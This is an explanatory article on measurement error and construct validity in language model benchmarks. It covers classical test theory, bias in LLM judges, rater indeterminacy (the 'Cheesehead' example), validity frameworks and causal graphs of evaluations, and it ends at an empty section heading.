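# Measurement Error and Construct Validity in Language Model Evaluation Scores

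## What goes into an evaluation score

An evaluation score for a language model is a number that summarises how the model behaved on a set of tasks, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly or the share of its replies that readers found offensive. Developers use these scores when deciding whether to release a model, and researchers use them to compare models. A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them.

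The score is a measurement, and like a thermometer reading or a school mark it contains error. Reliability is the degree to which the score would stay the same if someone reran the evaluation under equally acceptable conditions. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the ability or property that people take it to reflect. Psychologists call this ability or property a construct. Reasoning, helpfulness and toxicity are constructs that nobody can observe directly. Benchmark designers often define their constructs poorly or turn them poorly into tasks, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

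### From one prompt to a percentage

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives toxic replies. Its staff write 1,000 prompts, collect the chatbot's reply to each, ask a rater whether the reply is toxic, yes or no, and report the percentage of yes answers. The chatbot is the target system. Each item consists of a reply, the rating instruction and the permitted answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues analyse evaluations of this kind in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) and call the goal "prevalence estimation".

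Survey researchers have long listed the errors that each stage of a survey can add. These errors can come from whom the sample leaves out, how a question is worded, who asks it, and who fails to answer. Researchers call their sum "total survey error". In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) adapts this approach and its name to language models as "total evaluation error".

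In the toxicity case, error can enter before the chatbot responds. The 1,000 prompts stand in for everything users might type. If none of them elicits coded hate speech, the percentage leaves out that kind of toxicity, however carefully the raters work. Messing gives this example of a precise but incomplete estimate.

A chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt. Asked for a line teasing a friend, it might reply "William is such a Cheesehead!" on one run and something else on another. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and usually draws among them at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature zero the model takes the most probable piece every time, which should remove the variation but does not always. Messing cites work in which accuracy still varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage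 points, because the computing infrastructure carried out the same calculation in different ways.

The reply then goes to a rater with an instruction, such as to say whether it is derogatory toward a person or group. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024), the source of the Cheesehead sentence, draws the stages of an evaluation as a causal graph that starts with the instruction text. An American rater may know "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers football fan and answer No, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer Yes. The instruction is ambiguous because it does not settle which reading applies. Other instructions are vague because they leave open how rude a reply has to be before it counts. Either fault can produce indeterminacy, where an item has more than one defensible answer.

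Evaluators usually merge several people's ratings into one gold label, the answer they will treat as correct. If five people rate whether the William reply is toxic and two answer Yes, a majority vote makes the gold label No. Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings, also uses a cutoff of half. A cutoff of 30% would label the same reply toxic. The merged label also hides why the raters disagreed. Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes: raters interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, or they find both answers reasonable but the form allows only one. Many evaluators collect only one rating per item, so they cannot see any disagreement. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one rating differed from the decision based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items.

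Having people rate every reply is slow and expensive, so evaluators often collect human ratings for a small sample, use them to check a second language model, called the judge, and let the judge rate the rest. The judge introduces its own errors. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that judges often use a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and that they fail to separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. When Messing had three judges rate 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge affected the ratings far more than the wording of the judge's prompt did.

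A short program grades a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, and even that can go wrong. In Messing's tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, one version of the prompt didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many answers were cut off. Marking them wrong would have made a formatting problem look like a lack of knowledge, so Messing excluded that version from the main analysis.

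What remains is arithmetic. With each Yes coded as 1 and each No as 0, the score over N items is

X = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

If 80 of 1,000 replies get a Yes, the company reports 8%. The figure doesn't show whether the William reply was counted as a 1 or a 0, or how close the vote was.

### Observed score, true score and error

The standard notation for all this comes from psychological and educational testing. Classical test theory, which many historians trace to Charles Spearman's work on correlation in 1904, splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

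X = T + E

"True" has a technical meaning here. The true score is the average that would result from repeating the same procedure infinitely many times, each time independently. The error is the gap between one run and that average, so over many runs it averages zero. A true score can therefore be quite wrong in the everyday sense. If the judge always overlooks sarcasm, it does so in every one of the imagined repetitions, and the mistake sits inside T. To bring it into view, write T as the quantity the evaluator wanted, θ, plus a bias B:

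X = θ + B + E

E is random error and B is systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difference using people's heights. If a ruler is held at a slightly different angle each time, the readings scatter around the right value, and their average gets closer to it as more readings are taken. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of ten thousand profiles is very precise but too high.

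Suppose that 10% of the chatbot's replies are toxic, and that the judge catches three quarters of them and never flags a harmless one. The score will then be around 7.5%. With 100 replies, the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is about 2.6 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 13% and includes the true 10%. With 10,000 replies, the interval shrinks to between 7.0% and 8.0% and excludes it. Random error falls with the square root of the number of replies, but the bias of 2.5 points stays the same.

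Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The 95% intervals came from one judge with one prompt wording, and the target was the average over three judges and five wordings. The intervals covered the target about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

Random errors in yes/no ratings can also bias a score. Suppose 10% of replies are toxic, and human raters who understand toxicity perfectly press the wrong button on 5% of items, at random. The errors do not cancel out, because there are nine harmless replies to mislabel for every toxic one. The expected score is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%, and rating more items would only estimate that 14% more precisely. Collecting more ratings per item reduces the bias: if three such raters vote on each reply and their errors are independent, the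 expected score drops to about 10.6%.

Whether an error counts as random or systematic thus depends on what the evaluator repeats. A judge's leniency is a constant bias if a company always uses that judge, but part of the random variation if the company draws a new judge each time. The same applies to whole benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that many flawed tests of mathematical reasoning could together give a good estimate of the ability by the law of large numbers, given a formal model of how the tests relate to it. This can work if the flaws differ from test to test, but adding tests will not remove a bias they all share, such as rewarding familiarity with the same kind of textbook problem.

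### A repeatable score of the wrong thing

Chehbouni and colleagues, following the political scientists Adcock and Collier, associate random error with reliability and systematic error with validity. For reliability, classical test theory has a formula. Across a set of target systems, it is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

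If the true scores of a group of chatbots have a standard deviation of 4 points and the random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is 16/(16 + 1), or about 0.94. Because the formula doesn't include θ, a high value shows that the procedure separates the systems consistently, but not which property it separates them by. Later statisticians divided Var(E) into components for items, prompts, judges and other sources of error.

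Guerdan and colleagues describe a rule under which raters answer Yes whenever a comment contains a word from a fixed list of derogatory terms, and No otherwise. This removes all the ambiguity from the Cheesehead item, since the word is either on the list or not. Here is how the rule might work out with invented numbers for two chatbots.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
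| Toxic replies | 100 | 200 |
| Toxic replies with a listed word | 30 | 10 |
| Harmless replies with a listed word | 50 | 20 |
| Score under the rule | 8% | 3% |
| Actual share of toxic replies | 10% | 20% |

The rule gives identical scores when applied twice to the same replies. Scores vary a little with fresh replies, but the gap between the chatbots is 5 points and the standard error is about 1, so B would look safer in nearly every repetition. B is actually twice as toxic, but its insults are veiled and the word list misses them. Testing specialists call this construct underrepresentation. Most of A's flagged replies are harmless, such as those that quote a slur to explain it. They add construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that are unrelated to toxicity.

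A company can report that 8% of replies contain a listed word without further justification, but if it calls those replies toxic, it has to show that the word list measures toxicity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) makes the same distinction with an imagined test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. A psychologist who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs other kinds of evidence to rule out rival explanations, such as that it might measure academic ambition. The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, on which Cronbach and Meehl both served, that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test.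 Theorists have argued ever since about what validity is, and in particular whether it belongs to a test or to an interpretation of its scores.

Four years later, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, by methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Running the word list again tests reliability, because the method is nearly identical. To test validity, a panel of people could read the replies in full, and they would disagree sharply with the list about chatbot B.

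### Kinds of validity evidence

Content evidence shows that the items are a fair sample of the domain, for example that the prompts invite both coded and open abuse. Criterion evidence shows that the score agrees with an outside measure that evaluators already accept, taken at the same time or later, such as the rate of user complaints after release. Convergent evidence shows that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones based on different methods. Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not agree too closely with measures of something else, such as how often a chatbot swears.

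Human ratings are the obvious criterion for a toxicity judge, but Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is supposed to check. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and they saw no reason why that observation should outrank a test score. Researchers have validated language-model judges mostly by correlating their scores with human ratings, and Chehbouni and colleagues raise a similar objection to this practice. Researchers often use SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters saw five summaries at once and used a scale from 1 to 5. In later studies, language-model judges rated summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and one study gave its judge no definition of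 fluency.

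## Stating what the score is meant to measure

If evaluators never define fluency, each rater uses their own definition, and nobody can say afterwards what the score measured. Evaluators can prevent this by writing a short statement before they choose any items. It should contain the claim the score must support, the construct in that claim and its parts, and the decision that someone will make with the result.

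*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* (Chouldechova et al., 2024) proposes stating what a score is meant to measure as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For a toxicity score, the amount is a percentage, the concept is toxicity, an instance is one reply, and the population might be all of a chatbot's replies to customers in a month. Together, these four terms describe the estimand, the exact quantity that the score should estimate.

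The purpose of a score determines which conversations to sample. A company that wants to know what a typical customer will see needs a sample of ordinary conversations, while a team building filters may prefer replies to people who deliberately provoke the chatbot. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* and point out that systems nobody has used yet have no real conversations to sample. Replaying the logs of an older chatbot is a poor substitute, because what users type next depends on the chatbot's last reply. Some evaluators simulate users instead, and then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

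### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels, adapting Adcock and Collier's 2001 scheme. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word such as "reasoning" or "demeaning". Evaluators narrow it to a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition with a list of the observable things that count and a rule for combining them. They use this definition to build measurement instruments, such as rating guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules. They then apply the instruments to data to get the measurements.

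The main example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators might pick three groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and then look through research on language for patterns that mark demeaning text, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The systematized concept is the number of times these patterns occur. Human annotators could then count them using written guidelines.

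Keeping the definition separate from the instruments helps to locate faults. If a colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs, the definition needs fixing, and better annotators won't help. A bug that drops one pattern from the total can be fixed without changing the definition. The separation also lets more people critique the definition. Someone with a disability who can't check a classifier's code can still object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

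Wallach and colleagues recommend checking the result with the kinds of evidence psychologists use and some less familiar ones. Face validity means only that the definition and instruments look reasonable. Hypothesis validity is the extent to which the measurements reproduce something already known, such as that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the numbers. For example, a company that suppresses whatever its instrument flags might also block useful replies to disabled users who want help writing about their own lives.

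Machine-learning researchers often build a benchmark without first defining precisely what it should measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, defined stereotypes broadly and relied on crowdworkers to apply the definitions. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Similar criticisms date back to at least 2021, when Jacobs and Wallach examined fairness metrics and Raji and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticised broad claims that rest on narrow tasks.

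### "This model reasons well"

A law firm choosing a model to draft research memos might hear that a vendor's model reasons well, but "reasoning" can mean many things. Education researchers define even "mathematical reasoning" in several competing ways, and benchmark designers have interpreted it in different ways too. Wallach and colleagues contrast MATH, whose creators had problem solving in mind, with FrontierMath, whose creators were interested in what AI might contribute to mathematical research.

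One workable definition of reasoning is reaching conclusions that the given information supports. The definition also excludes repeating a memorised answer. In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues recommend stating such exclusions, called negative definitions, when people disagree about a concept.

The next step is to list the sub-abilities. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, takes them from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which many specialists in mental testing consider the best-supported account of human cognitive abilities. In that theory, reasoning includes inductive tasks such as continuing a sequence, deductive tasks such as syllogisms, and planning tasks such as searching for a solution over several steps. An inductive item might be "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?", where the correct answer is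 21. The metric could be a weighted average of the share of correct answers on each task. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing sequences | 90% | 75% |
| Syllogisms | 80% | 80% |
| Planning | 40% | 70% |
| Average with equal weights | 70% | 75% |
| Average with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 78% | 75% |

The two sets of weights give opposite rankings, so the weights are part of the definition of what the score measures, and the evaluator should choose them before seeing any results. An average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that this may be acceptable in a general index but not where one kind of failure rules a system out. If the firm's memos depend on planning a search through case law, the firm would do better to set a minimum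 score for planning than to rely on either average.

An evaluator who tested only sequences would report 90% for A and 75% for B and recommend the wrong model to this firm. This is construct underrepresentation, the same fault as in the word list that missed veiled insults. Freiesleben traces the danger to the habit of designing a benchmark for a complex ability directly, often with whatever data are available, and notes that psychologists regard this as bad practice. They recommend listing the parts of the ability first and then building a test for each.

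Underrepresentation can also occur within one part of a construct. AIME, an American mathematics competition used in many benchmarks, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that scores on these problems would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers. Reynolds similarly argues that a high score on legal questions fits two hypotheses equally well: that the model is good at legal reasoning, and that it recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources. Only items on which the two hypotheses predict different results can distinguish them.

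### How the evidence grows with the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, argue that the evidence an evaluation needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, or a construct, which an evaluator can't. Accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. They then ask how far the claim is from what the evaluator measured. Their main example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a web search.

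Suppose a model scores well on GPQA. The narrowest claim is that it can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The evaluator has measured this directly, but still has to check whether the items cover those subjects. The evaluator also has to check whether the result would hold in other settings, which Salaudeen and colleagues call external validity. Expert authorship helps with coverage, although some subfields may be missing. The GPQA paper does not compare the benchmark with other multiple-choice science tests.

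To support the wider claim that the model can answer science questions in general, the evaluator also needs criterion evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other tests. The GPQA paper reports how well human experts do, which gives a reference point, but it does not correlate scores with real graduate exams.

The claim that the model has general reasoning ability needs all of this evidence and more. The items have to reflect the parts of reasoning, and the scores have to agree with other measures of reasoning and differ from measures of knowledge and memory. GPQA tested non-experts who could use Google, which goes some way towards meeting the last requirement. Even so, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high score might come from specialised knowledge or memorisation.

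Salaudeen and colleagues consider it a practical advantage of their approach that the narrowest claim still holds when the widest one fails. An evaluator who cannot show that a model reasons can still report how well it answers science questions. Salaudeen and colleagues also ask for stronger evidence where errors would do more harm, so they require independent replication for the claim that a model reasons well enough for medical triage, but not for the claim that it reasons well enough for a puzzle game.

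Criterion validity can't be assessed for some constructs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies this framework to properties such as situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in. It leaves out criterion validity because there is no accepted measure of these properties to compare a new test with.

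The law firm's decision depends on more inferences than any claim about GPQA. The firm has to infer from a benchmark score how well a product built on the model will draft memos, from those drafts how good the memos will be after lawyers correct them, and from the corrected memos what policy to adopt. Reynolds warns that good evidence for each step does not guarantee good evidence for the whole. One study might show that scores carry over to new benchmark questions, and another that lawyers catch most errors in a tool's drafts. If the first study tested a bare model on supplied texts and the second a product that searches a database, neither shows that the model's scores carry over to the product. An evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to legal research tools that vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations because of their design.

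Reynolds describes an invented case in which a firm tests the product on its own files. Its lawyers review and correct 200 memos on termination clauses and 200 on reasonable notice, and the firm will tolerate serious defects in at most 3% of the corrected memos. Serious defects remain in 1 of the termination memos and 18 of the notice memos. With 95% confidence, the defect rate is below 2.35% for termination clauses and above 5.90% for reasonable notice, so the evidence supports using the product, with review, for termination clauses only. The firm can reach this conclusion without settling whether the model reasons. At most, the benchmark helped the firm choose which products to test.

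### Three accounts of validity

A vendor who wants to say that the model reasons cannot avoid the question in this way. Psychologists and philosophers have defended three main accounts of what would make such a statement correct. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that scores can correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. Wallach and colleagues cite this finding as a threat to benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, and it also helps to distinguish the three accounts.

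Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of predicted relations among constructs and between constructs and observable behaviour. In humans, for example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be largely independent of emotional intelligence. An evaluator writes down such predictions and compares them with the scores of many models, using statistical methods psychologists developed for this purpose. The network for reasoning does not link it to how often numbers appear in a text collection, so a correlation between that frequency and scores on a reasoning benchmark counts against the benchmark or, less plausibly, against the network.

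Samuel Messick, from 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the argument that leads from a score to its interpretation and use. In Kane's (2013) approach, the evaluator states that argument as a series of inferences with their assumptions, and gives more support for more ambitious claims. The frequency finding undermines one of these inferences, from the problems tested to problems with rarer numbers. If a company uses the model only on problems with common numbers, its argument might still hold.

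Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the scores. On this account, the finding suggests that something other than reasoning produced part of the variation in scores. Even a benchmark without this flaw would not be valid unless reasoning is a real attribute of the model that causes its scores.

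Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best at present. The causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Messick and Kane's account covers so much, including the ethics of using a test, that it is hard to say where construct validity is established. It also does little to clarify what "reasoning" means, and Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Such a network gives the term meaning without assuming anything about what exists inside the model.

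Defenders of the causal account can point to interpretability research, which tries to find the internal components that produce a model's behaviour. Researchers have traced some narrow abilities, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, and might one day do the same for reasoning. Freiesleben answers that the results for complex abilities are still fragmentary, but this is an objection to the current evidence, not to the causal account. Experiments to find internal components are also easier to run on models than on people, since a researcher can disable part of a model and repeat the test.

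A second reply accepts that nobody can measure an attribute the model doesn't have, and concludes that people should stop speaking of its reasoning ability. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because words for abilities help people describe and predict what models do. Still, the reply has some force, because withholding the word would keep readers from taking "reasoning" to mean what it means in people and drawing broad conclusions from it, which also concerns Freiesleben. A third reply identifies the ability with the behaviour itself. But a model's answers to one kind of question do not cause its answers to another, so this version describes patterns of association, much as Cronbach and Meehl do.

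Reynolds defends the inferential account, replying that the criticism misses the purpose of Kane's method. An evaluator can apply the method, as the law firm did, to examine a proposed use step by step without defining "reasoning". A network might show that benchmark scores relate to reasoning exactly as theory predicts without showing whether lawyers will notice the model's mistakes.

Borsboom and colleagues object to the network account that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben responds that real causes would produce systematic correlations, so finding the predicted ones is at least a necessary condition for validity. This condition is weak if the other measures in the network are doubtful. Sühr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that relying on such correlations can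 be circular, because if earlier benchmarks of "intelligence" measured something else, a new benchmark that correlates with them probably does too. They want any test of a trait with a human counterpart to correlate strongly with indicators of the human trait.

The hardest part of meeting that requirement is deciding where the network should come from. Freiesleben would start with the human one, so that the word keeps its usual meaning, and revise it if necessary. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which contradicts the human pattern. Either the tests are poor or abilities fit together differently in language models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since their designers are only beginning to validate them. The pattern may also change as developers build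 new kinds of model. Krakauer (2026), in a preliminary analysis that Reynolds cites, found that a single component explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived.

Psychologists have seldom followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them use networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Freiesleben expects faster progress with language models, because giving the same model another hundred tests takes few resources. Salaudeen and colleagues, who also consider networks vital for claims about constructs, found in 2025 that AI researchers still lacked an explicit one. Until they have one, Kane's method better supports decisions about a particular use, and there is no agreed standard for judging a general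 claim that a model reasons.

### What benchmark designers do in practice

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark designers take even the first steps. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences: ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS from 2018 to 2024, and ACL, NAACL and EMNLP from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened the titles and abstracts and kept 522. In a check on 50 articles that people had also classified, it kept 8 of the 9 that belonged in the review. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles, accepted 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

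According to these reviewers, 78.2% of the articles define what the benchmark measures. They judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that other researchers use the same word differently or that no clear definition exists. In 53.4% of the articles, the designers offered some evidence that their benchmark measures what they intended. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were easy to obtain.

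These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of articles on which the reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. A value of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than they would by guessing at random, and 1 means they always agree. The average of 0.524 is moderate, but on whether an article defines its phenomenon the reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.073. Two people who each answered "yes" at random for 78% of articles would agree more often, about 66% of the time. Kappa was 0.317 for whether a definition is contested and 0.305 for whether the designers offer evidence of validity. The reviewers, too, evidently found it unclear what counts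 as defining a phenomenon. Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, far more than the 21.8% that the review implies.

The corpus ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the percentages may not describe the tests that developers now use most. The review's eight recommendations do not depend on these percentages. Bean and colleagues illustrate them with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems.

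| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Its creators name both the ability (informal reasoning) and the task, but do not separate reasoning from reading comprehension |
| Measure only that phenomenon | They gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Choose representative items | The writers worked from varied prompts; reworded versions of the questions would help |
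| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The problems are new |
| Prepare for contamination, where test items leak into training data | It has no secret reserve of items, and models do worse on fresh questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Its creators report several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | They did not, though later researchers did |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | They explain how it improves on older problem sets, but not how it relates to logical reasoning in general |

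Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning requires a clearer argument.

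## Drawing a causal graph of the evaluation

Even a precise definition of the construct does not specify what else could affect the score. Evaluators can show their assumptions about these other factors in a causal graph, a diagram of the variables in an evaluation with arrows from causes to effects. The standard kind is the directed acyclic graph (DAG).

### How to read the graph

Each node in a DAG is a variable, such as the wording of a question or the answer a model gives. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first can directly change the second. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no direct effect. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, so no variable ends up causing itself.

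Two variables can be correlated for several reasons, and each has its own pattern of arrows. One may cause the other, either directly or through a variable in between, called a mediator. A mathematical problem, for example, affects a model's answer through the prompt that expresses it. Or both may depend on a third variable, called a common cause or confounder. Selection can also produce a correlation. If benchmark designers keep only the questions that an older model got wrong, they keep hard questions and questions with faulty answer keys. Easy questions in the final set are then more likely than hard ones to have a faulty key, even if difficulty and faulty keys were unrelated in the original pool.

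The same result can fit more than one graph. Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025) demonstrate this in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, using the finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models do better at arithmetic when the numbers are common in their training data. In one graph, a number's frequency affects both whether it appears in a question and how accurately the model answers. A team that never looked at the training data might draw numbers at random, notice that some lead to more mistakes, and conclude that those numbers have a property called "difficulty". A more cautious graph replaces the arrow from frequency to accuracy with an unknown common cause of both. Razeghi and colleagues reported a correlation and made no causal claim, so their data fit the cautious graph as well as the first one. Telling these two graphs apart would require changing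 the frequencies and retraining the model.

An unmeasured node can also change the conclusion of a comparison. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 base models (models not yet tuned for chat) on MMLU and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. With the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. Around that time, developers began to describe practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into a model's early training. A model's date could therefore affect its score through practice with that type of task as well as through better knowledge and reasoning.

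Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could not measure this practice because most developers do not publish their training data, so they gave every model the same extra practice before testing, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between older and newer models fell to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Scores still rose with the computation used in training, and more regularly than before, so the extra practice had not made all the models equal. When the researchers gave copies of the older models a shorter round of practice, the copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the original gaps between older and newer models. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps may differ in size for current ones.

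### From the instruction to the score

Guerdan and colleagues based their 2024 graph on a review of more than 80 papers about evaluation. The graph describes tests in which the target system and human raters answer the same multiple-choice question. Here the target system has to classify the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!", as a moderation tool or a judge would, whereas earlier it was a chatbot's own reply. The table follows this item through the graph, with invented ratings and an invented response.

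| Node | What directly affects it | Cheesehead item |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction text | The evaluator's choices | Is the statement derogatory? (A) Yes, (B) No |
| Reasonable readings | Instruction text | A football fan; a wartime slur |
| Valid response set | Reasonable readings | {Yes, No} |
| Human ratings | Instruction text, each rater's background, mistakes | Three No, two Yes |
| Gold label | Human ratings, rule for combining them | No |
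| Target system's response | Instruction text, the model | Yes |
| Measured performance | Gold label, response | Counts as wrong |

The valid response set contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instruction. An evaluator who uses a gold label in effect assumes the set has one member. The Cheesehead item has two valid responses, so the model loses a point for an answer that many Dutch readers would consider correct.

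The instruction text is a common cause of the gold label and the response. When the label and response agree, the model may have judged the statement well, or it may only have interpreted the question as the raters did. A model trained mostly on American text will probably associate the question with football. If a Dutch panel replaced the American one, the gold label might change to Yes, which would lower the model's score even though its answer stayed the same.

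An evaluator could fix the ambiguity of the Cheesehead item by adding context, such as that the speaker and William are watching a Green Bay game. A vague instruction, which leaves the dividing line unclear, needs a better definition. Guerdan and colleagues give "stereotype" as an example of a poorly defined concept that makes a task vague. With the Cheesehead item, raters who all understood the football reference could still disagree about whether friendly teasing is derogatory. They would need a rule, such as that affectionate nicknames do not count as derogatory.

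Raters also make mistakes. If one rater misses a word and marks "Have a nice day" as derogatory, the item's ratings change, but its valid response set is still {No}. The ratings might then show the same four-to-one split as those of an ambiguous item, so the graph has separate nodes for the ratings and the valid response set.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that evaluators of safety and harm generally cannot just delete every item with more than one defensible answer, because many people consider such judgements inherently subjective. Other researchers keep the whole distribution of ratings as a "soft label", for example 60% No and 40% Yes, and train models to predict it. This distribution is a good target only if the raters make few mistakes and resemble the people who will use the system. It also combines the different causes of disagreement into one number.

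### Two ways of counting correct answers

Write R for the target system's response to an item, G for the gold label and V for the valid response set. Measured performance is the probability that the response matches the gold label, and what Guerdan and colleagues call true performance is the probability that the response is in the valid response set:

M = P(R = G)

M* = P(R ∈ V)

If the gold label is always a defensible answer, every response that matches it is also in the valid response set. True performance therefore cannot be lower than measured performance, and the difference consists of responses that miss the gold label but are still defensible:

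M* − M = P(R ≠ G and R ∈ V)

An item with only one valid answer cannot add to this difference, so the whole gap comes from indeterminate items.

Raters sometimes agree on an answer that no reasonable reading supports. A model that gives the same wrong answer then gets credit for it, and the full formula subtracts those cases:

M* − M = P(R ≠ G and R ∈ V) − P(R = G and R ∉ V)

If the second term is larger than the first, the score is too high. This can happen when a model has learned the same misconceptions as its raters.

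Guerdan and colleagues illustrated the gap with an experiment on random data generated to follow the graph, with no real raters or language models. Measured performance was lower than true performance, and the gap grew as they raised the proportion of indeterminate items. If the gold label is defensible, the definitions already imply that measured performance will be lower, so the experiment is mainly useful for showing how the gap grows under their assumptions. It doesn't estimate the size of the gap on any actual benchmark.

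"True performance" is also a lenient standard. On a Yes/No item with two defensible answers, any response counts as correct, even a random guess. If every item were like this, all models would score 100% and the test could not distinguish between them. A wide gap between the two measures is therefore a reason to rewrite the items as well as to distrust the score.

Some users will not want to treat both answers as equally good. A moderator may prefer to filter out any comment that is toxic under at least one reading, and would then count a No on the Cheesehead item as a failure. In their follow-up, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) leave this decision to whoever uses the ratings.

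### Putting bounds on true performance

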